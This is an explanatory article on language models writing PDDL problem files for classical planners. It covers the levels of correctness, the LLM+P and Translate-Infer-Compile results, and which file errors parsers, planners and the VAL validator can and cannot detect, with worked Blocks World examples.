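# Planning goals and problem files written by language models in PDDL, and how often they are correct

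## What a PDDL problem file contains and what it means for one to be correct

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of the starting state, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. Planners commonly read their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set out its syntax in *PDDL* for a planning competition held that year, hoping that research groups would test their planners on shared problems in comparable notation.

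Writing PDDL takes expertise that most people with a task to plan do not have, so researchers have begun using large language models to write it. A person describes the task in ordinary language, the model translates the description into PDDL, and a planner solves the result. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers and technical reports on language models that build or refine planning models. The translation is the weak point, because if the PDDL file describes a different task from the one the person meant, the planner can solve it correctly and the plan will still be no use to them.

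### The planning problem and its two files

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for the translation from text to PDDL, use the standard set-theoretic definition. A classical planning problem is a tuple $(L, S, A, \gamma, s_i, g)$, where

- $L$ is a finite set of propositions, facts such as "b2 is on b3" that are either true or false;
- $S \subseteq 2^L$ is a set of states, each state being the set of propositions that are true in it;
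- $A$ is a set of actions, each with preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and facts it makes false $\mathrm{del}(a)$;
- $\gamma(s,a) = (s - \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$ gives the state that follows when somebody carries out action $a$ in state $s$;
- $s_i$ is the initial state;
- $g \subseteq L$ is the set of goal propositions, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state: $S_g = \{s \in S \mid g \subseteq s\}$.

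A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $s_i$ to some state in $S_g$, where each action's preconditions are true when it is executed. Actions with plain lists of preconditions and effects go back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS is now also the name of the basic subset of PDDL that uses such actions.

Blocks World, the field's usual toy example, has a table, some blocks and a robot arm that lifts one block at a time. Five predicates (templates for facts, with slots for objects) describe it: `(on x y)`, `(on-table x)`, `(clear x)` for a block with nothing on top, `(holding x)` and `(arm-empty)`. The four actions are `pickup` and `putdown`, which move a block off and onto the table, and `unstack` and `stack`, which move it off and onto another block. To `unstack` b2 from b3, the arm must be empty, b2 must be clear and b2 must be on b3.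 Afterwards, those three facts are false, and `(holding b2)` and `(clear b3)` are true.

PDDL divides this material between two files. The domain file contains the predicates and actions, and so fixes $A$ and $\gamma$ for every task of the same kind. The problem file contains the objects, initial state and goal of one task. $L$ comes from filling the slots of every predicate with the objects in every possible way, and neither file lists it. Three blocks give 19 propositions, which have 524,288 subsets, but the arm can reach only 22 of these. In what follows, a correct domain file is given, and the language model writes only the problem file.

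### A three-block example

One of Zuo and colleagues' examples has three blocks. Block b1 stands alone on the table, b2 sits on b3, and the task is to turn each tower upside down. They give it in words, and in the layout of their dataset it comes out like this:

```
(define (problem invert_1_2)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3)
  (:init (arm-empty)
         (on-table b1)
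         (clear b1)
         (on-table b3)
         (on b2 b3)
         (clear b2))
  (:goal (and (arm-empty)
              (on-table b1)
              (clear b1)
              (on-table b2)
              (on b3 b2)
              (clear b3))))
```

The `define` line names the problem, and the name doesn't affect the task. The `:domain` line links the file to the domain file with the five predicates and four actions, and `:requirements` declares that the STRIPS subset is enough. The `:objects` line lists the blocks. They have no type label because Planetarium uses the competition version of Blocks World, which has no types. In a domain with types, the line would contain something like `b1 b2 b3 - block`.

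The `:init` section describes the initial state. It lists the empty arm first, then two facts about the lone block b1, which is on the table and clear, and then three facts about the other tower, from the bottom up. The `:goal` section joins its facts with `and`. A tower of one block looks the same upside down, so the goal repeats the facts about b1. The other tower now has b2 at the bottom and b3 on top. This task has no `:metric` line, which problem files in richer versions of PDDL can use to name a quantity for the planner to minimise or maximise.

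Four actions solve it: `(unstack b2 b3)`, `(putdown b2)`, `(pickup b3)`, `(stack b3 b2)`.

Nothing in the file corresponds to the phrase "invert each tower". The guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that the facts in both the initial state and the goal should be ground, meaning that their arguments are named objects rather than variables (some dialects allow quantified goals, though not every planner accepts them). So whoever writes the file has to work out where each block ends up. For this reason, Zuo and colleagues supply two versions of the description. The explicit one spells out every fact ("b3 should be on b2"), so the writer has to do little more than change the notation. The abstract one mentions two stacks of heights 1 and 2 and asks for each to be inverted, so the writer must work out the individual facts.

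### Missing facts in the initial state and in the goal

Suppose the writer forgets `(arm-empty)`. The consequences depend entirely on which section it is missing from.

If `:init` omits the fact that the arm is empty, no plan exists. By convention, `:init` lists every fact that is true at the start, and all others, in the guide's words, "are by definition false" (logicians call this a closed-world assumption). The arm is then neither empty nor holding a block. `pickup` and `unstack` need an empty arm, and `putdown` and `stack` need a block in the arm, so no action is possible.

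Leaving the same fact out of `:goal` changes nothing. Goal facts are requirements on the final state, and under this open-world reading, a fact left out of the goal may be true or false in that state. Here it must be true, because the other five goal facts place every block on the table or on another block, which leaves none for the arm to hold.

This task is small enough to count every correct way to write the goal. The six propositions in the file above are the only ones true in the target arrangement, so every correct goal is a subset of them. Checking all 64 subsets against the 22 reachable states leaves 17 that are true only in the target arrangement. One consists of `(on b3 b2)`, `(on-table b1)` and `(on-table b2)`, and another of `(on b3 b2)`, `(clear b1)` and `(clear b3)`. Both describe the same goal, although they share only `(on b3 b2)`. That fact alone is not enough, because b3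 is also on b2 when b1 is on b3, under b2, or in the arm.

Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on the domain and the initial state as well as on the goal. Zuo and colleagues allow a goal to leave out a fact if it is true in every goal state reachable from the start. Blocks World allows many such omissions because blocks constrain one another. Their second domain, Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, allows far fewer. If the goal gives every ball a room, the grippers must be free, so the goal need not mention them. But if it leaves out one ball's location and there are at least two rooms, no other fact determines where that ball should go, so the omission changes the task. A line-by-line comparison of two goals cannot tell these cases apart, so Planetarium needs an algorithm to decide whether two files state the same task.

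### What the planner guarantees

Fast Downward is the most common planner in this literature. According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011), it first translates the propositions into variables that can each take several values. In the paper's example of a parcel service, one variable records where a parcel is, replacing a separate true-or-false proposition for each possible location. The program then analyses how the variables depend on one another, and finally searches forward from the initial state, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

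Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) chose classical planners for *LLM+P*, an early system that joined GPT-4 to Fast Downward, because most are sound and complete, which means that any plan they return is logically correct and that they return one if one exists. Many can also find the shortest plan, given enough time.

How much Fast Downward's output shows about a file depends on its many search settings, which determine whether the search is complete. The program's developers discussed this in February 2026 in a thread that gabi (2026) opened, *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*. Their tests include a small Blocks World task with no solution. With A\* search, a standard complete method, the expected result is a verdict that the task is unsolvable. With enforced hill-climbing, a faster method that can miss solutions, the expected result is only that the search ended without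 finding a plan. Optimality also depends on the settings. Liu and colleagues ran one configuration that guarantees shortest plans and another that does not, each with a limit of 200 seconds, and a search that runs out of time proves nothing about the file.

All of these guarantees apply only to the two files, because the planner does not take the person's description as input. Suppose the model got the example's initial state wrong and wrote the second tower upside down, with b3 already on b2. The goal would then hold from the start, so the planner would return a plan with no steps. That plan would be correct for the file, but it would leave the real tower unchanged. This is Zuo and colleagues' main objection to evaluations that only check whether a planner can solve the generated file, since they count valid PDDL as a success even when it has nothing to do with the instructions.

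### Levels of correctness

"Correct" can thus mean several things when said of a problem file. From the least demanding to the most:

1. A file is parseable if a PDDL parser can read it.
2. It is domain-conformant if it uses only objects that it declares, and only the predicates, argument counts and types of its domain file.
3. It is solvable if some plan exists for it, whatever task it states.
4. It is semantically equivalent to a reference problem, the file that a benchmark's authors treat as the right translation, if both state the same planning task up to the names of objects and goal facts that follow from the others.
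5. It is faithful if it states what the person asked for.

Papers define the levels of correctness slightly differently. Zuo and colleagues report separate figures for files that are parseable, solvable and correct, where "correct" means equivalent to the reference. To count as parseable, a file must have valid syntax and also convert into the graph format that their equivalence test uses. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) check domain conformance separately and also use two measures that do not fit neatly on the ladder.

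Structural match is the stricter of these. A file passes only if it has exactly the same objects, initial facts, goal facts and metric as the reference, apart from the names of objects. This is easy to compute for any domain, but files can fail because of harmless differences. If the six-fact goal above is the reference, 16 of the 17 correct goals fail. Rosa and colleagues therefore use structural match to measure how often a model reconstructs the benchmark's own file, and do not take a failed match to mean that the file is wrong.

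Their other measure, operational success, needs no reference file. A file succeeds if it passes the parser, the conformance check and the planner, then a separate program that validates the plan, and finally a language model that compares the file with the description. A deployed system could run roughly these checks, since a user with a new task has no reference file. Rosa and colleagues warn that passing them does not prove that a file is faithful to the description, because the conformance check looks only for violations of the domain file, the planner and validator test only whether a plan can be executed, and the language model accepts some unfaithful files and rejects some faithful ones.

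The gap between semantic equivalence and faithfulness is narrower, but it exists because a reference problem is only one encoding of one reading of the text. If the text says to "make a tower of height 3", a model may correctly pick any three blocks in any order. Planetarium has a special mode that accepts every permutation in such cases. Without it, the benchmark would reject faithful files for using different blocks from the reference. An unfaithful file can also be accepted if it matches a reference that misrepresents the description.

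No program determines whether a file is faithful. Rosa and colleagues checked this by hand for a sample of 24 files, comparing each with the description rather than the reference. Even a file that matches the description may not be what the person wanted, if the description left out something its writer took for granted.

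## How a language model writes the problem file and a planner solves it

In LLM+P, by Liu and colleagues, the language model only translates the problem into PDDL, and the Fast Downward planner does all the searching. The design is simple enough that later work has used it as a baseline, and its failures are easy to trace to either the language model or the planner.

### From a task in English to a plan

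The paper's running example starts with five blocks in a single tower, ordered b1, b2, b4, b3, b5 from bottom to top. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. Liu and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for a plan directly. It listed six moves, but the fourth is impossible because it puts b2 on b5 when b3 is already there.

LLM+P divides the job differently:

1. A human expert writes the domain file once, for all tasks of the same kind.
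2. The system builds a prompt from an English description of the domain, one worked example (a simple task in English together with its problem file), the new task, and a request for the new problem file without explanations.
3. The language model writes the problem file.
4. Fast Downward takes this file and the expert's domain file and searches for a plan.
5. The language model translates the plan into English.

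For the five blocks, the planner returned twelve actions, two for each of six moves. The moves are the same as GPT-4's own, except that the planner correctly puts b2 on the table in the fourth.

Liu and colleagues justify this division of work by treating PDDL as another language. Rewriting a task in PDDL is then close to machine translation, which language models do well, and the planner does the search. Their Blocks World texts suit this view because they are explicit descriptions. The planner's guarantee does not cover the fifth step, where the model could still misstate a correct plan, but a robot could skip that step and execute the PDDL actions directly.

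The system assumes that a chatbot can detect when a request calls for a planner, that someone supplies the domain file, and that someone supplies a worked example. Liu and colleagues leave the first to future work. The other two require human labour, but only once per domain rather than once per task.

### What the worked example supplies

To show why the worked example is there, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the five-block problem file without one. A correct initial state for this task looks like this, with comments on the two places where GPT-4's version differed:

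```
(:init (arm-empty)     ; GPT-4 wrote (empty)
       (on-table b1)   ; GPT-4 left this out
       (on b2 b1)
       (on b4 b2)
       (on b3 b4)
       (on b5 b3)
       (clear b5))
```

The domain file has no predicate `empty`, so GPT-4's file is not domain-conformant. GPT-4 also gave the blocks the type `block`, which the domain file in the paper's appendix does not declare. Even with these names corrected, no plan would exist. The goal requires b1 to be on top of b2, but the action `pickup` requires the block to be on the table, and the file lacks `(on-table b1)`, so the arm can never lift b1. GPT-4 did get the goal right, turning the three requested relations into three `on` facts.

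Liu and colleagues then added a worked example, and GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve directly. Like the new task, the example had five blocks in one tower, described in the same sentence patterns. It differed only in the order of the blocks and in the goal.

Among other things, the example gives the model the names of predicates. The prompts that Liu and colleagues print describe the domain in English, and only the planner receives the PDDL domain file. Without an example, the model has to guess that the expert wrote `arm-empty` and not `empty` or `hand-free`. With one, it can copy the names if the example uses every predicate the new task needs. LLM+P solved no task in any domain without the example, but a model that had never seen the predicates was bound to do badly, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to translate.

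Some failures aren't caused by missing vocabulary. A list of predicate names would not have prevented the mistakes in one that Liu and colleagues print from Tyreworld, a domain about changing tyres. The task has three hubs, three nuts, three flat tyres and three intact ones, but the model's file has only one of each. The intact tyres start uninflated and should end inflated, but the file has `(inflat intact-tyre)` in both the initial state and the goal. The goal also requires the intact tyre to be on the hub and in the boot at once, although the person wanted the flat tyres in the boot.

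### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on seven domains from planning competitions. These were Blocks World, Tyreworld, Barman (mixing cocktails with a shaker and shot glasses), Floortile (robots painting a pattern on a grid of tiles), Grippers (several robots carrying balls between rooms), Storage (hoists moving crates into a depot) and Termes (a robot building structures out of blocks and climbing on them). Scripts generated 20 tasks per domain, each with an English description and a reference problem.

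The paper's versions use different models and report different figures. For the earlier version, Liu and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, because they had no programmatic access to GPT-4. They set its temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most probable output. They gave Fast Downward 200 seconds per task and ran it in a configuration called LAMA. This configuration does not guarantee the shortest plan, so the figures count tasks for which the system found any acceptable plan.

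| Domain | Direct planning, no example (%) | Direct planning, with example (%) | LLM+P, with example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 0 | 85.0 |
| Blocks World | 0 | 0 | 56.7 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 53.3 |
| Grippers | 10 | 15 | 95.0 |
| Storage | 0 | 0 | 65.0 |
| Termes | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Tyreworld | 0 | 40 | 80.0 |

LLM+P solved two thirds of all tasks, while the same model planning directly with an example solved about 8%. The direct plans failed because the model did not keep track of preconditions. In one Termes task it placed a block on a diagonal neighbour, which the robot cannot reach, and in a Storage task it moved a hoist between two areas that are not connected. Tyreworld was the exception because the actions for replacing a tyre always come in the same order and only the number of tyres varies, so the model could use the example plan as a template.

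For the final version, in September 2023, Liu and colleagues switched to GPT-4, again at temperature 0 and with the same search limit, and counted optimal plans separately from plans of any length. LLM+P found optimal plans for 95% of the tasks in Grippers, 90% in Blocks World, 85% in Storage, 20% in Termes and none in Floortile. Without the worked example, it again solved nothing. The success rate in Floortile fell from 53.3% to zero despite the better model. The stricter demand for shortest plans could account for some of that drop, but a later rerun suggests that the problem files were at fault.

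Liu and colleagues blame most of LLM+P's failures on misspecified problem files, typically a missing initial fact that leaves the task with no solution. A few failures belong to the planner. They ran the davinci experiment three times, and since the model produced identical files each time, they attribute all variation in the results to the search. In Blocks World, Floortile and Termes the spread is about what one task in 20 would cause if the planner solved it in some runs and not in others. (Their explanation can't be complete, because direct planning in Tyreworld also varied, by 5 points, with no planner involved.)

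What counted as a success is less clear. Every task had a reference problem that the generated file could have been compared with. In a footnote to the earlier version, Liu and colleagues mention software that automatically checked whether the predicted file was "correct for the given problem", but they do not name it or explain what it compared. The final version does not describe a comparison with the reference problems either, and the file errors it discusses are mostly ones that show up when the planner finds no plan. The cautious reading is that a success means only that the planner found a plan for the generated file, and that an unknown share of these plans could be for the wrong task.

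### How much the model has to write

The idea of combining language models with planners slightly predates LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues present as the first framework to bring the strengths of classical planners into language models. Collins and colleagues paired a language model with a symbolic planner in 2022, and Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a model write PDDL for instructions to a household robot. The systems in this literature differ mainly in how much of the problem file the model writes.

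At the least, the model writes only the goal. If the task takes place in a simulator or a game, a program can read the objects and the initial state from it and print them as PDDL, so the model only has to translate what the person wants. Xie and colleagues and Balyo and colleagues tested models on goals in this way. Both mistakes that Liu and colleagues point out in GPT-4's failed file for the five blocks were in the initial state, so combining its three goal facts with a machine-written initial state would have given a correct file. This approach needs a reliable record of the current state, which a user who types a description into a chatbot doesn't have.

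LLM+P has the language model write the whole problem file. Much of a problem file is routine, and in some domains the routine part is long. A Floortile task with five rows and three columns has 15 tiles. Its initial state uses 44 facts to record which tiles lie above, below, left and right of each tile, and 13 more to record that the tiles without a robot are clear. The person who describes the task doesn't list these facts individually, but a model that writes the file directly has to produce all of them, and one mistake can change the map.

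In a third arrangement, the model writes something shorter than PDDL, and a program derives the routine facts from it. Agarwal and Sreepathy (2024) call their version Translate-Infer-Compile (*TIC*).

### Translate-Infer-Compile

One of Agarwal and Sreepathy's examples is a Barman task with five shot glasses, all clean at the start. The description names only four of them, because only four will hold a cocktail. A correct problem file needs five glass objects and five facts saying that a glass is clean. Agarwal and Sreepathy report that models that write the file directly sometimes produce only four of these facts, one for each named glass.

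**Translate.** The language model writes what the description contains, and no more, in Answer Set Programming, a logic language of facts and rules. The number of glasses becomes `cardinality(shot, 5)`. The sentence about clean glasses becomes the rule

```
init(clean(X)) :- object(X, shot).
```

which means that whatever is a shot glass is clean in the initial state. The rule is the same length for five glasses as for fifty.

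**Infer.** A logic solver works out everything that follows. It finds four named glasses and a stated total of five, so it creates the fifth and applies the rule to all five. It also applies domain rules that a person wrote in advance. In Floortile, one such rule makes every tile clear unless a robot stands on it, and others derive each tile's neighbours from its row and column.

In the compile step, ordinary code writes the objects, initial facts and goal facts to a problem file. It includes a fact only if the domain file defines its predicate, so no invented predicate can reach the planner.

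This last safeguard has a drawback that Agarwal and Sreepathy do not discuss. If the model invents a predicate, the compiler drops the fact that uses it without giving a warning. If that fact was part of the initial state, the task may become unsolvable, and somebody will notice. If it was part of the goal, the planner receives an easier task than the person set and may well solve it, so the error can go unnoticed.

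Agarwal and Sreepathy ran their method on LLM+P's own tasks and compared each file with the reference problem. With one worked example per domain, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reached 100% in all seven domains. Google's PaLM 2 did too in every domain except Floortile, where it reached 90% and cut off its output in two of the 20 tasks.

They also replaced the worked examples with a general prompt containing examples from an invented domain and a short description of the real domain's types and predicates. GPT-4 still scored at least 95% in every domain, whether it translated in one call or three. GPT-3.5 scored zero in Barman and Storage. So the general prompt works only with a model that can follow long instructions, while the worked examples brought all three models to nearly the same level.

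The perfect scores depend a good deal on the handwritten rules, some of which add information missing from the task description. The Floortile descriptions mention that each robot can paint in white or black, but not which colour it starts with. Agarwal and Sreepathy's rules give white to robot1 and black to robot2. A typical Termes description specifies a height of 3 at one position and no unplaced blocks. The rules add a goal height of zero for every other position on the grid. A person might well want that, since it stops the robot from leaving its scaffolding behind, but a file without those goals would also be a fair reading of the description.

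A translator can learn such conventions from a worked example or a rule, but not from the description. Both methods' scores therefore reflect how well they match the benchmark's conventions as well as how well they interpret the text. Translate-Infer-Compile benefits more from this because its developers can write the conventions down as rules. A company with its own planning domain could do the same. Agarwal and Sreepathy acknowledge that their approach requires this modelling work, and they hope that language models could speed it up.

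### Plans found and files that match

As a baseline, Agarwal and Sreepathy had the same three models write the problem files directly, as in LLM+P. They scored the files instead of the plans, so their figures provide the file accuracy that Liu and colleagues did not report. The last column gives results for a second set of descriptions, which GPT-3.5 had paraphrased.

| Domain | PaLM 2 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4, paraphrased tasks (%) |
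|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 75 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocks World | 10 | 71.7 | 88.3 | 100 |
| Floortile | 0 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Storage | 0 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Termes | 0 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Tyreworld | 35 | 55 | 71.7 | 0 |

GPT-4's figures for Blocks World and Grippers are almost the same as its rates of optimal plans in LLM+P, which are 90% and 95% respectively. In Floortile, the figure and the rate are both zero, so the translation failed there, not just the search.

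In Storage and Termes, the two measures differ in opposite directions. In Storage, LLM+P found optimal plans for 85% of the tasks, but only 40% of the files matched the reference problems in the rerun. Missing connections between areas probably contributed. A description may mention that two areas are connected, and the reference problem needs that fact in both directions. A file with only one direction fails the comparison, but the planner can still find an optimal plan if that plan never uses the missing direction. In Termes, 53.3% of the files matched, but LLM+P found optimal plans for only 20% of the tasks, possibly because the search ran into its time limit. These are separate runs, perhaps on different releases of GPT-4, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, they make it hard to treat the share of solved tasks as a measure of translation accuracy.

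The file scores have their own bias, against direct writing. Agarwal and Sreepathy's program first checks that both files have the same types and equal numbers of objects, initial facts and goal facts, then tries every way of renaming the objects within each type. Like a structural match, it rejects a goal that leaves out a redundant fact. This affects Translate-Infer-Compile less because its rules are designed to produce the same facts as the reference problems. Some of the direct files that failed may have been correct.

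That makes the last column difficult to interpret. The paraphrases are mild. In Grippers, "robot3 is in room3" became "Robot 3 is in room 3", and free grippers became grippers that are "currently not holding anything". GPT-4 fell from 95% to 0% on these, while in Blocks World it improved to 100%. Agarwal and Sreepathy attribute lower scores on this dataset to longer and more complex sentences, which fits the modest drops in their own method better than GPT-4's drop to zero. Under such a strict comparison, one small deviation that GPT-4 repeated in every file could also produce that zero, but they do not publish a breakdown of the errors.

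The column does show how much direct writing depended on the form of the text. LLM+P's original descriptions come from scripts, so a new task has nearly the same sentences as the worked example, with other names and numbers. The model can get much of the problem file right by imitating the example line by line. For the paraphrases, Agarwal and Sreepathy kept the old example and changed only the new task, and direct writing no longer matched any reference file in five of the seven domains. Translate-Infer-Compile with its worked examples stayed at 100% with GPT-4 and at 80% or more with GPT-3.5.

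### What newer models change

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, and the more recent evidence comes from other tasks. Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in a pipeline with checks and repair. Both models scored close to the maximum for operational success on most classical planning sets, but their agreement with the reference files varied more. Better models have therefore not closed the gap between how often a planner accepts the files and how often they match the reference, which was already visible in the Storage domain in 2024.

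The case for handing the search to a planner has changed since 2023, when it rested on the models' near-total failure to plan by themselves. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners* (2025), whose tables include models from 2026, tests language models that receive a task in PDDL and write the plan directly. GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Blocks World task. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, Claude Opus 4.8 solved half the tasks and GPT 6 Sol only 2%, although GPT 6 Sol solved every task in Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations. A 2026 model may therefore solve every task in one domain and almost none in another, and users can't easily tell in advance how it will do in theirs.

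These figures are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who gave the models English. The newer tests gave the models finished PDDL files, so the translation had already been done. Even when a model plans well, the problem file is still necessary for verification, because a program needs an initial state and a goal to check any plan against.

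## Which errors a parser, a planner and a plan validator can detect

A parser, a domain-conformance checker, a planner and a plan validator can each check a generated problem file without a correct answer to compare it with. Rosa and colleagues run them in this order, before a language-model critic compares the file with the person's description. None of the four programs takes that description as input, so they can only detect errors that show up in the PDDL itself.

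### What each program takes in and returns

The parser reads the text of the problem file and returns either its structure or a syntax error. It detects a missing bracket, but it accepts any fact with the correct syntax, whatever words are in it. Parsers can differ even about syntax. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) describes a competition problem whose object list names a type but no objects. Two older validators accepted the list, but the paper's validator, which follows the published grammar, rejected it.

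The domain-conformance checker compares the problem file with the domain file and lists any undeclared objects, unknown predicates, wrong argument counts and wrong types. It checks each fact separately, so it accepts `(on b2 b2)`, in which a block rests on itself.

The planner takes the same two files and returns a plan or a failure, and a failure can have several causes. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists separate codes for running out of time, running out of memory and receiving invalid PDDL. Invalid PDDL shares its code with command-line mistakes. In *Revise exit codes for malformed input files*, Claudia (2025) proposed separating the two. Another developer replied that bad PDDL used to crash the translator, the component that reads the files, but that the translator is now responsible for checking them. The planner therefore repeats much of the work of the first two programs. A pipeline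 that records only "no plan" can't distinguish an unknown predicate from an unsolvable task or a slow search.

The plan validator in most of this literature is VAL. According to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, it takes a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans, parses and type-checks them, and then tests whether the plans are valid. If an action's precondition is false, VAL also works out how the state would have to change to satisfy it. If a plan starts by picking up b3 while b2 is still on top of it, VAL's advice would be to make `(clear b3)` true.

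For STRIPS tasks, Abdulaziz and Lammich's formal definition of a valid plan agrees with the usual one, which requires the plan to lead from the initial state $s_i$ to a state that contains the goal $g$. An empty plan is therefore valid exactly when $s_i$ already contains $g$. The language model wrote both $s_i$ and $g$ in the problem file, so if it got the goal wrong, VAL tests the plan against the wrong goal.

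VAL can detect mistakes by the planner, but these seem to be rare. Rosa and colleagues report 24 runs with three language models, and in each run the share of files with a plan equals the share with a valid plan, so VAL apparently didn't reject any plans.

VAL has bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich constructed a case in which it accepts an incorrect plan because it confuses `(P O AOB)` with `(P OA OB)`, two different facts whose arguments contain the same letters in the same order. VAL also crashed on 111 of their competition instances. They wrote their own validator and proved in a theorem prover that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid for it (the proof doesn't cover the parser). If the problem file contains a goal the person didn't intend, their validator would still accept a plan that achieves it, because it checks the plan only against the problem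 as written.

### Faulty goals in the three-block example

The three-block example starts with b2 on b3 and should end with b3 on b2, and b1 and b2 on the table. The following overview keeps the correct initial state and varies the goal. A dash means the file never reaches that check.

| Goal in the file | Parser | Conformance | Planner | VAL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket missing | fail | – | – | – | no plan |
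| `(on-top b3 b2)` | pass | fail | – | – | no plan |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on b2 b3))` | pass | pass | unsolvable | – | no plan |
| `(on b2 b3)` | pass | pass | 0 actions | valid | nothing moves |
| `(on b3 b1)` | pass | pass | 4 actions | valid | b3 ends up on b1 |
| `(on b3 b2)` | pass | pass | 4 actions | valid | right, or one tower of three |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on-table b2))` | pass | pass | 4 actions | valid | right, if the plan is optimal |
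| All six correct facts | pass | pass | 4 actions | valid | right |

The conformance checker needs only the domain file's list of five predicate names to reject the invented predicate `on-top`, since the file calls the relation `on`. It accepts the contradictory goal because each of the goal's two facts is legal by itself. The planner can detect the contradiction with a complete search, which goes through all 22 reachable states and finds none that contains both facts.

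A model that swaps the two arguments of `on` writes `(on b2 b3)`, which is already true, so the planner returns an empty plan and VAL accepts it. A rule that rejects empty plans would catch this error, but it can also reject a correct file. People seldom ask for what they already have, but one of the text and PDDL pairs that Zuo and colleagues print asks for a tower of five blocks that is already standing.

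The goal `(on b3 b1)` names the wrong block. The resulting plan has the usual length and differs from the intended one only in the last argument of the last action, so a person skimming it could miss the error.

The incomplete goal `(on b3 b2)` has two shortest plans:

```
(unstack b2 b3) (putdown b2)     (pickup b3) (stack b3 b2)
(unstack b2 b3) (stack b2 b1)    (pickup b3) (stack b3 b2)
```

The first plan leaves b2 on the table, as the person intended. The second puts b2 on b1 and ends with all three blocks in one tower. An optimal planner may return either, and the choice can depend on the arbitrary order in which the search considers the actions. Anyone who judges the file by where the blocks end up will therefore pass or fail it depending on which plan the planner happened to return.

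Adding `(on-table b2)` breaks the tie. The goal is still incomplete because it allows b1 to end up on b3 or in the arm, but both outcomes take extra actions. A planner that guarantees shortest plans will therefore leave b1 where it is and produce the right result, even though the file states a different task. A planner without that guarantee might move b1 and produce the wrong result.

### Faulty initial states

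With the six-fact goal, leaving any one fact out of `:init` makes the task unsolvable, so the planner detects all six omissions. For example, without `(on-table b3)` the arm can never lift b3, and without `(clear b1)` the goal fact `(clear b1)` can never become true.

That success is partly due to the long goal, though. The shorter goal of `(on b3 b2)`, `(on-table b1)` and `(on-table b2)` is equally correct, but with it the planner no longer needs `(clear b1)`, so it finds the intended plan and the missing fact goes unnoticed.

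False facts have the opposite effect. Suppose `:init` contains the false fact `(on b3 b2)` as well as the correct `(on b2 b3)`, so that each block is on top of the other. The planner then needs only two actions, `(unstack b2 b3)` and `(putdown b2)`. Neither action removes `(on b3 b2)`, which is one of the goal facts, and the other goal facts are now true too. On the real table, the three blocks lie side by side, so the goal is not met. This pair of facts would make a goal impossible, but in an initial state it makes planning easier, and no program in the pipeline compares the two facts.

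If the model instead writes that all three blocks are on the table and clear, the planner returns `(pickup b3)` and `(stack b3 b2)`. VAL accepts this plan too, but a real arm could not carry it out because b2 is actually on b3. This error would at least be discovered during execution.

The pattern follows from the definitions. Take two states $s \subseteq s'$, where $s'$ has some extra facts. In the STRIPS subset, preconditions only require facts to be true, so any action that is possible in $s$ is also possible in $s'$. Moreover,

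$$\gamma(s,a) = (s - \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a) \;\subseteq\; (s' - \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a) = \gamma(s',a).$$

The same reasoning applies to each later action, so any plan that works from $s$ also works from $s'$. Extra facts in `:init` therefore can't make a solvable task unsolvable or its shortest plan longer.

Leaving facts out of the goal can't make a solvable task unsolvable either. If $g' \subseteq g$, then every state that satisfies $g$ also satisfies $g'$, so any plan for the full goal $g$ is also a plan for the shortened goal $g'$.

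If the intended task has a plan, extra facts in `:init` and missing facts in `:goal` don't make the file unsolvable, so the planner can't detect them. The exception is a domain where some actions require a fact to be false, because an extra initial fact can then block a plan. The planner can detect missing facts in `:init` and extra facts in `:goal`, but only if they block every plan.

### Reported errors by part of the file

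The next table sorts errors by where they occur. The swapped goal is the example worked out above, and the other examples come from Liu and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues, Rosa and colleagues, and Agarwal and Sreepathy.

| Part of the file | Error | Example | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and types | type unknown to the domain | types added to Blocks World | conformance |
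| Objects and types | too few objects | one wheel hub where the text has three | none, if no fact names the missing ones |
| Initial facts | invented predicate | `(empty)` for `(arm-empty)` | conformance |
| Initial facts | missing fact that every plan needs | floor tiles with no connection between them | planner |
| Initial facts | missing fact that some plan can do without | a spare shot glass not marked as clean | none |
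| Initial facts | false fact | a tyre that is inflated from the start | none, unless it blocks every plan |
| Goal facts | contradiction | a tyre both on the hub and in the boot | planner |
| Goal facts | missing or wrong fact | `(on b2 b3)` for `(on b3 b2)` | none, if the goal is reachable |
| Metric | missing line | no request to minimise recharging | none |

How easily a program detects an error has little to do with how serious the error is. Zuo and colleagues found that models consistently add types to their Blocks World and Gripper files, although the domain files in the prompt have none. They suspect that the models recall versions of these domains from their training data. A strict conformance checker rejects files with these added types. But accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types, so many of the files were otherwise correct.

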